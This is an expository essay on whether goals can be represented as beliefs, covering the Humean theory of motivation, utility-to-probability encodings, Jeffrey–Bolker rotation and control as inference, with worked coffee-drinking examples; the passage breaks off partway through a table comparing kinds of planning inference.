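# Goals encoded as beliefs: control as inference, active inference and return-conditioned policies

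## Belief, desire and the probability tools used to model them

Several frameworks in machine learning and neuroscience use the same mathematics to describe what an agent wants and what it expects. In control as inference, a method for choosing actions that maximise reward, the designer adds an imaginary observation of success and works out which actions would best explain it. Active inference, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, treats goals as prior expectations about what an organism will sense. A return-conditioned policy model predicts which action somebody took, given the situation and the score that followed; the user then requests a high score and carries out the predicted action. Each framework represents the goal as a probability or a condition. Most philosophers of action would say that an agent needs desires as well as expectations, and that the two are distinct.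 Either these frameworks show that a desire can be an expectation, or they still contain desires under a different label.

An agent gets up from its desk, walks to the office kitchen and comes back with a cup of coffee. We can explain the walk by saying that the agent wants coffee and believes the kitchen has some. We can also say that it expects to be drinking coffee in five minutes, registers that its hands are empty, and moves until the expectation comes true. These descriptions would have different implications if the coffee tin were empty. An agent with a want and a belief would stop believing that the kitchen has coffee but still want some, so it might try the café across the road. For an agent with the expectation, the empty tin would be evidence against that expectation, and the description doesn't specify whether the agent would drop it and sit down again or keep it and head for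 the café.

### The Humean theory and direction of fit

The view that wanting and believing are different states, and that action takes both, goes by the name of the Humean theory of motivation, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, break it into three claims:

1. To explain why somebody took a means to an end, one needs both a belief and a desire.
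2. Desires do not reduce to beliefs.
3. Only desires have motivational force.

One can accept some of these claims and not others. A philosopher who thinks that desires are a special kind of belief can agree that only desire moves people to act, and reject only the claim about reduction. That is the claim the probabilistic frameworks call into question.

*How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a doctoral thesis critical of the Humean theory, discusses an apparent counterexample, taken from the philosopher G. F. Schueler, to the claim that action needs a desire. A man reluctantly goes to the last committee meeting of the year, telling himself that he has no desire whatsoever to go. Humeans answer that he wants something the meeting is a means to, such as his boss's goodwill. The thesis replies that "desire" then covers any way a person might relate to a purpose, and that ordinary speech contains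 no such notion. This seems right about ordinary speech, but it does little harm to the theory as Junker and colleagues state it, because they follow Donald Davidson in counting any "pro-attitude" as a desire, including approval, preference and the judgement that an act is dutiful. However, a judgement that an act is dutiful looks much like a belief, so this broad definition makes the claim about reduction harder to defend.

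Desires are usually distinguished from beliefs by their direction of fit, meaning whether a mismatch between mind and world calls for a change in the mind or in the world. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) supplied the standard illustration. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance", and he cannot fix it by crossing out "butter". If the detective's record doesn't match what the man bought, the detective can fix the mistake by changing the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record, and desires are like the shopper's list.

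Anscombe's story is about norms, because it concerns where a mistake lies. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, explained direction of fit by what mental states are disposed to do. He restated the account in a 1994 book, which Sobel and Copp (2001) quote in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. For any proposition p, such as "the road is dry", a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p. A desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to make p true.

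Sobel and Copp object to the account's appeal to perception. A driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles but keeps believing that the road is dry, because she knows the appearance is an illusion. The appearance must therefore be one that she accepts as evidence. But to accept something as evidence against p is already to have a belief, so the account explains belief in terms of belief. They also give counterexamples. Fred remains sure that it will not rain while he watches black clouds roll in and admits how they look. Jim will not let any appearance shake his conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but stops whenever they start to lose, so her desire fades in response to the very evidence that a desire is supposed to survive. They think a normative version does no better. If a belief is a state that one should hold only when it is true, and a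 desire is a state that the world can merely satisfy, one must already know how truth differs from satisfaction, which is what the account was meant to explain.

The circularity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define belief and desire from scratch. It matters less for a computational model, where the evidence is an explicit input and we can check which numbers change when it arrives. The counterexamples still apply, however, because a test that measures only resistance to evidence cannot distinguish a very stubborn belief from a desire.

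### Three ways for a desire to be a belief

People have meant at least three things by the claim that desires are beliefs, and an argument against one may not refute the others.

They may mean that to want something is to believe it good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) tentatively traces this idea to Socrates. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* describes a similar view, that to desire to do something is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it, meaning a consideration that counts in its favour. One attraction of this view is that desires respond to argument. A friend who is asked whether she wants your spare plane ticket to China will think about the sights, the food and the weather, which is how people behave when deciding what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection to such views that rats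 seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good. Lewis's theorem, a result in decision theory by the philosopher David Lewis, also targets this sense of "desire as belief".

Others mean that to want something is to believe that it will happen, and such a belief is not about whether the thing is good. Predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain's main function is to predict its own sensory input, uses this sense. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press quote Friston and two co-authors, who describe desired outcomes as simply "those that an agent believes, a priori, it will obtain". The view has to explain which self-fulfilling expectations are desires, because some plainly are not. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault,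 grows nervous, and for that reason serves that way. His belief helps cause the double fault, but he does not want it. If the serve had gone in, he would not have looked for another way to lose the point, whereas the coffee drinker who finds the tin empty looks for another way to get coffee.

A third proposal is a single state with both directions of fit, which philosophers call a "besire". Smith thought the idea incoherent because a perception that not-p would require such a state to both disappear and persist. Yon and colleagues argue similarly about reaching for a mug that one state cannot represent both where the hand is now and where the person wants it to be. The objection works if both directions of fit attach to the same proposition. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* avoids it by using two propositions. The state represents it as true that I have a reason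 to go to the kitchen and represents my going there as something to make true, so evidence that I have not yet gone does not count against either part.

That defence seems fair, but it helps only those who think that desires are beliefs about reasons or about the good. On the prediction view, the outcome the agent expects and the outcome it wants are the same proposition, so the defence doesn't apply, and a defender of this view has to find another explanation of how the state can persist despite evidence against it.

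### Belief and "Bayesian belief"

The word "belief" is also ambiguous. For philosophers, a belief is an attitude towards a proposition, and it is supposed to be revised when the evidence goes against it. In Bayesian statistics, and in nearly everything that Friston and his collaborators write, a belief is a probability distribution over possibilities. Junker and colleagues point out that a Bayesian belief has no built-in direction of fit, and that its direction depends on the decision-making machinery around it.

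The same probability distribution can represent a belief or a desire, depending on how it is used. Suppose a distribution gives probability 0.9 to "coffee at eleven" and 0.1 to "no coffee at eleven". A colleague who has watched an agent for a month might use this as a forecast, and should revise it if the agent gives up caffeine. An engineer might store the same distribution inside the agent as a preference distribution, which gives better outcomes higher probability and which the agent uses to rank its actions. If the agent then goes several mornings without coffee, it has reason to change its route but not its preference distribution.

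The claim that active inference has replaced desires with beliefs can mean two things. The first is that every quantity in the model is a probability distribution, which is a fact about notation that a Humean can accept. The second is that every quantity behaves as a belief does. A Humean must deny this, and the only way to check it is to look at how the model uses and updates each distribution.

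### Four tests

Four questions, answered below for the coffee drinker, make that check concrete. They refer to the agent's world model, which is the set of probabilities it uses to predict the results of its actions.

| Test | Belief that the kitchen has coffee | Desire to drink coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Does it yield to contrary evidence? | Yes. The sight of an empty tin removes it. | No. The agent sees the empty tin and still wants coffee. |
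| Can it vary while the world model stays fixed? | No. Without it, the agent predicts a different result from walking to the kitchen. | Yes. A tea drinker can share every one of the agent's predictions. |
| Does it rank actions? | Not alone. It helps to forecast where each action leads. | Yes. Given the forecasts, it puts actions that lead to coffee above the rest. |
| By what rule does the agent learn it? | By evidence about what is in the kitchen. | By something else, such as how the last few cups tasted. |

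Sobel and Copp's difficult cases are easier to classify using all four questions. Jim never revises his arithmetic in response to evidence, which on that test alone would make it a desire. But it doesn't rank outcomes, and without it he would expect a different amount of change at the till, so it is a belief. Sue's attachment to the 49ers does change with evidence. Still, another fan could make identical forecasts and support the other side, and the attachment determines which result Sue would choose if she could, so it is a desire, though one that responds to evidence in an unusual way.

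The tests do not clearly separate desires from beliefs about what is good. A belief that coffee is good can vary while the world model stays fixed, it ranks actions, and learning that the tin is empty does not change it, so the first three questions get the same answers as they would for a desire. Only the learning rule is left to distinguish the two, and a defender of the view that desires are beliefs about what is good will say that people learn what to want from evidence about what is good. The tests are much better at separating desires from expectations about what will happen.

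### Probability and choice

The conditional probability P(A | B) is the probability of A given B, which is P(A and B) divided by P(B). Bayes' rule follows from this definition and says how a hypothesis h should fare when evidence e comes in:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and P(h | e) is the posterior, the probability after it. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.8 to there being coffee in the tin. From the doorway, in poor light, the tin looks empty. A tin with coffee in it would look empty from there 10% of the time, and a tin without coffee 90% of the time. The posterior depends on these three probabilities and not on how much the agent wants coffee. The probability of the tin looking empty is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the posterior probability of coffee is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31.

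It appears in the choice of what to do. Decision theorists give each outcome o a number u(o), its utility, and score each action a by its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o), with the sum running over outcomes

Suppose coffee from the kitchen is worth 10, coffee from the café is worth 6 (it costs money and requires a walk), no coffee is worth 0, and the café is certain to have coffee. Before the glance, the kitchen scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 against the café's 6, so the agent goes to the kitchen. After the glance, the kitchen scores about 3.1, so the agent goes to the café. The agent would also have chosen the café if its belief had stayed at 0.8 but it had come to dislike the office blend, so that kitchen coffee was worth only 5 and the kitchen scored 4.

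The formula also expresses the claim that action needs both belief and desire. All actions tie if every outcome has the same utility, whatever the agent believes, or if every action leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, whatever the agent wants. Junker and colleagues accordingly class Bayesian decision theory as consistent with the Humean theory, along with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

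Reinforcement learning extends the single choice to a sequence. At each step t the agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, or over what remains of one. If walking to the kitchen and brewing each earn −1 and drinking earns +10, the return for the whole episode is 8, and once the agent has reached the kitchen the return still to come is 9. The probability of a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, is a product in which policy and world alternate:

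P(trajectory) = P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

The agent controls only the π factors. The other factors describe how the world works, so a learner that improves its results by changing them ends up with a false model of the world. When the agent cannot see the state directly, as with a tin across a dim room, it receives an observation whose probability depends on the state, and has to infer the state using Bayes' rule.

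A policy is a probability distribution, so it too is a Bayesian belief. In the Humean picture, however, a belief about the kitchen and a desire for coffee jointly produce the policy, which is distinct from both.

### Divergence and approximate inference

Most of the frameworks need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of q from p:

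KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) × log( q(x) / p(x) )

KL(q ‖ p) is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. Its value generally depends on the order of q and p. If q gives coffee and no coffee probabilities of 0.5 each, and p gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(q ‖ p) is about 0.51 and KL(p ‖ q) is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. KL(q ‖ p) grows large when q gives substantial probability to an outcome that is nearly impossible under p, and it is infinite if that outcome has zero probability under p.

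The size of the divergence between two distributions, p and q, doesn't determine which one should change. If p is what the evidence supports and q is the agent's opinion, the agent should change q to match p, as a detective corrects his record of what a shopper bought. If p is a preference distribution and q is the forecast for some plan, the agent should look for a plan with a different forecast, as a shopper goes back for the butter he left off his trip. The divergence is calculated the same way in both cases, and the direction of fit depends only on what is held constant.

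A major use of KL divergence is in variational inference, a way of approximating a posterior that would take too much computation to calculate exactly. If x is what the agent has observed and z is the hidden facts behind it, calculating the posterior P(z | x) with Bayes' rule requires P(x), which is a sum over every possible z. With fifty yes-or-no facts, that sum has about 10¹⁵ terms. Variational inference picks a family of simpler distributions q(z), such as those that treat the fifty facts as independent, and searches it for the one with the smallest KL(q(z) ‖ P(z | x)).

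That looks circular, since the posterior is the thing nobody can compute. The way round it is to substitute P(x, z) / P(x) for the posterior and rearrange:

log P(x) = E[ log P(x, z) − log q(z) ] + KL( q(z) ‖ P(z | x) )

E stands for the average over z drawn from q. The left-hand side does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the first term on the right lowers the divergence by the same amount. We can estimate the first term without knowing P(x). The divergence is never negative, so the first term never exceeds log P(x), which is why machine-learning researchers call it the evidence lower bound. With its sign reversed, it is the variational free energy, from which Friston's theory takes its vocabulary.

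In the coffee tin example, log P(x) is log 0.26, or −1.35. If q stays at the prior of 0.8 and 0.2, the lower bound is −1.86 and the divergence is 0.52, which add up to log P(x) allowing for rounding. If q is set to the true posterior of 0.31 and 0.69, the bound rises to −1.35 and the divergence falls to zero.

Ordinarily, x is something that has happened, like the tin looking empty. The algebra also works when x is something that has not happened but that somebody wants to happen.

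## Why a utility function can be rewritten as a probability distribution

To treat a hoped-for event as if it had been observed, a designer has to express how good an outcome is as a probability. The expected-utility formula makes this easy because it sums the products of probabilities and utilities. The order of the factors does not affect a product, so the arithmetic does not distinguish the belief from the desire.

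*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) shows that utilities and forecast probabilities can swap roles. Suppose that no utility is negative and that the utilities sum to κ. Dividing each utility by κ gives the new probabilities, and multiplying each forecast probability by κ gives the new utilities. Kitchen coffee, café coffee and no coffee had utilities of 10, 6 and 0, so κ is 16 and the new probabilities are 5/8, 3/8 and 0. The trip to the kitchen, which led to coffee with probability 0.8, now has utilities of 12.8, 0 and 3.2. Its expected utility is 5/8 × 12.8 = 8, as before. The swap proves the symmetry, but the resulting agent is a poor model of a mind, because its probabilities are the same whatever it does and its utilities depend on its plan.

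### The exponential encoding

A more useful method leaves the forecast alone and turns the utilities into a second distribution:

q(x) = exp(u(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(u(x))

The exponential makes every number positive, even if some utilities are negative, and dividing by Z makes the numbers sum to one. Taking logarithms gives log q(x) = u(x) − log Z. If p is the forecast for some plan, averaging both sides over p gives

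Σ p(x) × log q(x) = Σ p(x) × u(x) − log Z

The first term on the right is the plan's expected utility, and the left-hand side is the negative of the cross-entropy of p relative to q. Because log Z is the same for every plan, maximising expected utility is the same as minimising this cross-entropy.

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth interprets this cross-entropy as a description length. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of bits needed to describe what happens, using a code designed for q. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable things, as Morse code gives the common letter "e" a single dot. In Wentworth's example, a model gives high probability to there being a house. A finished house then takes fewer bits to describe than a pile of lumber, so a builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description.

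Halving the coffee drinker's utilities to 5, 3 and 0 changes none of its choices. The encoded distribution q then gives kitchen coffee a probability of 0.876, café coffee 0.118 and no coffee 0.006. Before the agent looks at the tin, the cross-entropy is 1.13 for the kitchen and 2.13 for the café, using natural logarithms. Looking at the tin changes the agent's forecast but not q, which raises the kitchen's cross-entropy to 3.59, so the agent goes to the café.

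The figure of 0.876 depends on how we scaled the utilities, so it isn't a forecast. If we had kept the utilities at 10, 6 and 0, kitchen coffee would have received 0.982, and the agent would have made the same choices. As Wentworth points out, each utility function corresponds to a family of distributions, one for every positive number we could multiply the utilities by.

Cross-entropy is the entropy of p, which measures how spread out the forecast is, plus KL(p ‖ q). An agent that minimised only the divergence would not always maximise expected utility, because for a given cross-entropy, a more uncertain forecast has a lower divergence. If the chance of coffee in the kitchen were 0.55, the kitchen would have an expected utility of 5.5 and the café 6. But the divergence would be 1.69 for the kitchen and 2.13 for the café, so this agent would go to the kitchen. Wentworth fixes this by counting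 more of the world's chance events as part of the outcome, until every plan has the same entropy and the divergence ranks plans as expected utility does.

Belief and desire remain distinct under the exponential encoding, even though both are written as probability distributions. The cross-entropy formula contains two distributions, and by the tests for telling beliefs from desires, p is a belief and q is a desire. Seeing the tin changes p but not q, and a tea drinker could share p while having a different q. Rosas and colleagues identify this encoding with the preferred outcomes of active inference, and they describe their framework as neutral between that philosophy and standard reinforcement learning. Control as inference uses the same exponential to set the probability of its imaginary observation of success.

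### The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

A different rewriting changes the beliefs themselves. It comes from a version of decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed and Ethan Bolker put on an axiomatic footing. Choose a function g that is positive for every utility in play. Multiply each probability by g(u) and renormalise, then divide each utility by g(u):

p′ = g(u) × p / N, where N = Σ g(u) × p

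u′ = u / g(u)

In each product p′ × u′ the two factors of g(u) cancel, so the new expected utility is the old one divided by N. If g(u) = α + βu, then N = α + β × EU, and

EU′ = EU / (α + β × EU)

For positive α this rises whenever EU rises, so both descriptions rank all plans in the same order.

Take a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, worth 1 and 3. The table gives three descriptions of an agent considering it.

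| g(u) | Beliefs | Utilities | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 1 + u | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 1 − u/4 | 3/4, 1/4 | 4/3, 12 | 4 |

A certain outcome worth 1.9 on the original scale has a utility of 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66, in the second description, compared with 0.67 for the gamble. In the third, the outcome has a utility of about 3.6 and the gamble has 4. All three descriptions predict that the agent will gamble, but that it will take the certain outcome if we raise its value to 2.1 on the original scale.

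With g(u) = 1 + u, the rotated beliefs give more probability to the better outcome, and a smaller gap between the utilities compensates. This describes an optimist with mild desires. The third description is of a pessimist who wants the better outcome very much, but the two can behave in exactly the same way.

The second row only partly supports the view that wanting something is expecting it, because the rotation moves some of the desire into the beliefs but can't move all of it. We can shift more by making α smaller, which brings the utilities closer together. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, the beliefs are about 0.25 and 0.75 and the utilities are 0.990 and 0.997, but we still need that small difference in utility to rank the plans. At α = 0, every outcome has the same utility, so every plan ties.

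Vladimir Nesov's *Bayesian utility* (2009) gives another way to interpret the rotated beliefs. Nesov multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and rescales the results to sum to one, which here gives 1/4 and 3/4. He calls this second distribution "shouldness". The rotated beliefs, 1/3 and 2/3, are a weighted average of the original beliefs (weight 1/3) and shouldness (weight 2/3).

In *Probability is real and value is complex* (2018), Abram Demski develops an idea of Scott Garrabrant's by drawing each event as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal length is the event's probability, and its vertical length is the probability times the event's utility. The arrow's slope is therefore the event's utility, and adding the arrows of two mutually exclusive events gives the arrow for their combination. The agent prefers events whose arrows point further anticlockwise. Rotating all the arrows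 by the same angle changes every probability and utility but keeps the agent's preference order.

Demski's example shows how strange the resulting beliefs can be. An agent must take a left or right path without knowing which of two equally likely worlds it is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). Going left is better, with an expected utility of 0.25 against −0.25. After a 30-degree rotation, the agent still goes left, but it now treats going left as evidence that it is in Right World, with a probability of about 3/4, even though its choice has no effect on which world it is in. Demski calls this correlation "definitely weird" but considers it a counterintuitive fact about preferences. He thinks the rotation suggests that probability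 and utility mean little in isolation.

Whether the rotation is possible depends on which preferences we take the agent to have. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) explains why the standard theory, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, fixes probabilities more tightly than the Bolker–Jeffrey theory. Savage's agent ranks every gamble that assigns outcomes to states, including impossible ones, such as a gamble in which a coin landing heads brings fine weather tomorrow. The Bolker–Jeffrey agent only compares propositions with the probabilities they already have. This leaves fewer preferences from which to infer probabilities, so they are less tightly fixed. But if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, only a constant g stays positive, and the probabilities cannot change even in the Bolker–Jeffrey theory. Demski accepts that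 Savage's axioms rule out the rotation, but considers this cheating.

### State-dependent utility

Bets reveal an agent's beliefs only if money is worth the same to the agent whichever way the event turns out. So although a bookmaker can attach a cash prize to almost any event, the resulting bets may not be realistic versions of Savage's gambles.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and she values money more if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. Suppose a dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case. A dollar payable on recovery is then worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to her, and a dollar payable otherwise is worth 0.9. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her will infer odds of one to three,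 and so conclude that she thinks he has a 25% chance of recovering.

The general result takes one line. For any distribution r that gives a positive probability to every state s that p does,

p(s) × u = r(s) × [ p(s) / r(s) ] × u

Changing the agent's probabilities from p to r and multiplying its utility in each state s by p(s)/r(s) leaves every expected utility unchanged. Because r can be almost any distribution, this gives more freedom than the rotation, which can only shift probability towards or away from good outcomes.

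Savage's axioms don't solve the problem. They guarantee that some utility function that is the same in every state fits the agent's choices, but *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) emphasises that taking this function to be the correct one is a further assumption. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) concludes that we cannot test whether the probabilities in Savage's model are the agent's beliefs. Savage admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

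Tsakas offers a way around this problem. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of receiving a placebo, and nobody tells his wife which treatment he got. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which treatment it was, so her bets about it reveal her beliefs without distortion. Suppose her bets imply a probability of 0.25 that he took the placebo if he recovers, and 0.5625 if he doesn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to the announced 0.5, so her overall probability of recovery must be 0.2. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery given the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1. Since a placebo changes nothing, this is also her probability of recovery before the trial. The method still assumes that she has no stake in which treatment he took, which her choices can't confirm, but this is far more believable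 than assuming she values money equally whether or not her husband can walk.

### The argument from indistinguishable choices

These results suggest an argument that the distinction between belief and desire is only a way of describing choices:

1. An agent's choices are the only evidence of what it believes and wants.
2. For any set of choices, more than one pairing of beliefs with utilities fits them all.
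3. If no evidence could favour one description over another, there is no fact about which is correct.
4. So there is no fact about which part of the agent is its belief.

The mathematics supports the second premise, apart from exceptions such as Broome's unbounded utilities. The third is a philosophical commitment that many people reject. The wife seems to have an opinion about her husband's chances, whether or not anyone can discover it. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft, calls those who would accept the argument constructivists and contrasts them with realists, who think that degrees of belief exist independently of preferences and help cause those preferences.

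The first premise seems to me​ the weakest.

People also say how confident they are. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves that an agent's preferences, together with facts about which events it is more confident of, can determine a unique probability function. One reader, replying to Demski, goes further and follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from conditions on coherent belief before introducing utility.

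Even if we grant every premise, it follows only that the boundary between belief and desire has no fixed place. Each of the competing descriptions still contains both probabilities and utilities, so the argument doesn't establish that desires are beliefs.

Watching how the agent learns does not reveal the boundary between belief and desire, because a distribution can respond to evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires and still have a desire mixed into it. Suppose the agent facing the gamble receives evidence that has a probability of 0.8 if the worse outcome is coming and 0.2 if the better one is. Bayes' rule takes the original beliefs from (1/2, 1/2) to (0.8, 0.2), and the rotated beliefs from (1/3, 2/3) to (2/3, 1/3). If we instead update the original beliefs and then rotate them, the weights are 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which normalise to the same (2/3, 1/3). The order makes no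 difference because updating and rotating both multiply each probability by a factor and renormalise.

Observed frequencies can distinguish the two descriptions. Over 900 independent repetitions of the gamble, the original beliefs predict about 450 good outcomes and the rotated beliefs about 600. If the count comes out near 450, the rotated beliefs are poor forecasts. An agent that learned its probabilities by counting would then settle near 1/2, whatever it wanted, while the rotated probabilities would stay at 1/3 and 2/3. Another reader of Demski's post gives a practical example from finance. Traders price derivatives using "risk-neutral" probabilities, which combine how likely an event is with how much money is worth if it happens. Investors pay extra for protection against a crash, so the risk-neutral probability of a crash is usually higher than the rate at which crashes occur.

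Calibration shows which distribution fits the world, but an agent may not believe that distribution. Some people are optimists with mild desires, and the rotated description is right for them. To identify such an agent, we have to look at how it produces its choices. Suppose one program stores the beliefs (1/2, 1/2) and the utilities (1, 3) in separate tables, and another stores the rotated versions. They make the same choices. An engineer then edits each program's utility table so that both outcomes are equally good. The first program still assigns probability 1/2 to the outcome that used to be better, and the second still assigns it 2/3. To describe the first program in rotated terms, we would have to say that its beliefs had moved from (1/3, 2/3) to (1/2, 1/2) although it had learned nothing.

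## Control as inference: the goal as an observation of success

A program that infers hidden causes from evidence can also choose actions. In control as inference, the designer adds a yes-or-no variable for success to the agent's world model and sets it to "yes", as if a sensor had reported it. The program then infers the actions from this imaginary observation. In *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, Toussaint compares this with perception, where the same methods infer the state of the world from the agent's observations.

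### From value nodes to optimality variables

Decision analysts draw a problem as an influence diagram, a network of chance events and decisions with a node for the value of the outcome. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 1988) describes a way to solve these diagrams with software that can only handle chance events. Cooper replaced the value node with a true-or-false chance event and rescaled the values into probabilities of "true", from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. In his example, the values run from −3 to 7 and the better action gives "true" a probability of 0.51, which converts back to an expected value of 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1.

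The coffee drinker's outcomes were worth 10, 6 and 0, so their success probabilities are 1, 0.6 and 0. If the kitchen has an 80% chance of having coffee, the probability of success is 0.8 for going to the kitchen and 0.6 for going to the café. These are the expected utilities divided by ten, so they rank the two trips correctly.

Cooper calculated the probability of success for each action. In *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, Shachter and Peot (1992) instead gave every action the same prior probability, treated success as observed, and asked which action was most probable. By Bayes' rule, an action's posterior probability is then proportional to the probability of success given that action, so the most probable action also has the highest expected utility. In the coffee example, the kitchen has a posterior probability of 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57.

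This works well for one decision but is inefficient for long sequences. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (2003), Attias treated a series of actions as hidden variables and inferred them by assuming that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. In 2006, Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey extended the approach to graded rewards with an algorithm that alternates between evaluating and improving a policy. Emanuel Todorov then identified a class of control problems that a single backward pass can solve.

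In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), Kappen, Gómez and Opper showed that problems in Todorov's class amount to minimising a KL divergence. In one demonstration, their program had to move a tower of four blocks to a new position in a set number of moves. They fixed, or "clamped", both the starting and final arrangements in the model, so the inference algorithm handled the goal in the same way as a known fact.

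Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, brought this work together with Brian Ziebart's research on maximum-entropy methods and became the standard reference.

### The derivation

Rewards add up over an episode, whereas the probabilities of independent events multiply. The exponential function turns sums into products, so Levine uses it to define an optimality variable Oₜ for each step:

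p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

A reward of 0 makes "yes" certain, −1 gives it a probability of 0.37, and −4 gives it a probability of 0.02. Rewards can't be above zero because probabilities can't exceed one. If some rewards are positive, a designer can subtract the largest reward from all of them. When every episode has the same number of steps, this multiplies the weight of every trajectory by the same factor, so it doesn't change any decision.

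The designer now sets Oₜ = 1 at every step. If all actions were equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(trajectory | every Oₜ = 1) ∝ P(trajectory) × exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) × … = P(trajectory) × exp(return)

To act, the agent needs a policy, which it can get by working backwards from the last step. Let βₜ(s, a) be the probability that every remaining step comes out "yes" if the agent takes action a in state s and acts at random afterwards. Then

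βₜ(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × βₜ₊₁(s′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, and βₜ₊₁(s′) is the average of βₜ₊₁(s′, a′) over the actions available there. After the last step, β is 1. The numbers β are known as backward messages, and the policy takes each action with a probability proportional to its message:

π(a | s) = βₜ(s, a) / Σ βₜ(s, a′)

### A two-step example

Suppose the agent knows that the kitchen has coffee. Walking there earns −1, and making coffee with either the filter or the press earns another −1. Walking to the café earns −1.5. Once there, the agent can order coffee, which earns 0, or tea, which earns −4. Four trajectories are possible:

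| Trajectory | Return | exp(return) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, filter | −2 | 0.135 | 0.272 |
| Kitchen, press | −2 | 0.135 | 0.272 |
| Café, coffee | −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.448 |
| Café, tea | −5.5 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The backward messages give the same result. In the kitchen, both actions have a message of exp(−1) = 0.368, so their average is also 0.368. In the café, the messages are 1 and 0.018, with an average of 0.509. One step earlier, the message for walking to the kitchen is 0.368 × 0.368 = 0.135, and for walking to the café it is exp(−1.5) × 0.509 = 0.114. The agent therefore goes to the kitchen with probability 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.114), or 54%, even though the best plan is to have coffee at the café.

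This happens because the method maximises something other than the return. Let Z be the sum of the exp(return) column, 0.498. When the world is deterministic, the divergence of a policy's trajectories from the posterior is

KL(policy ‖ posterior) = log Z − (expected return + entropy)

The entropy measures how random the agent's choices are. The divergence is zero when the policy matches the posterior, so the inferred policy has the highest possible sum of expected return and entropy. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximizes the same sum, and the two approaches are exactly equivalent in a deterministic world. When outcomes depend on chance, the posterior overstates the probability of good luck, which requires a separate correction. The inferred policy has an expected return of −1.80 and an entropy of 1.11, for a total of −0.70, while always having coffee at the café has a return of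 −1.5 and no entropy. The kitchen adds entropy because it offers two equally good ways to make coffee.

*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) reports that algorithms with this entropy term are more stable and often outperform versions without it. Designers can control the term's influence by dividing the rewards by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the coffee drinker goes to the café 98.7% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

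The scale of the rewards therefore affects behaviour. Halving an expected-utility maximiser's utilities changes none of its choices, but halving the rewards here raises the kitchen's share from 54% to 58%. Kappen and colleagues found a larger effect in a game in which two hunters can each catch a hare alone or catch a more valuable stag together. The hunters each went for a hare when the payoffs were scaled down and cooperated when they were scaled up.

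### The dispute over what kind of inference planning is

In the coffee example, the most probable trajectory goes to the café, but the most probable first action is to walk to the kitchen. "Planning as inference" can therefore mean different things. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, compare four:

| Type of inference | What it finds | First step in the example |
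|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The probability of each action, summed over everything that might follow | Kitchen, with probability 54% |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single most probable trajectory | Café |
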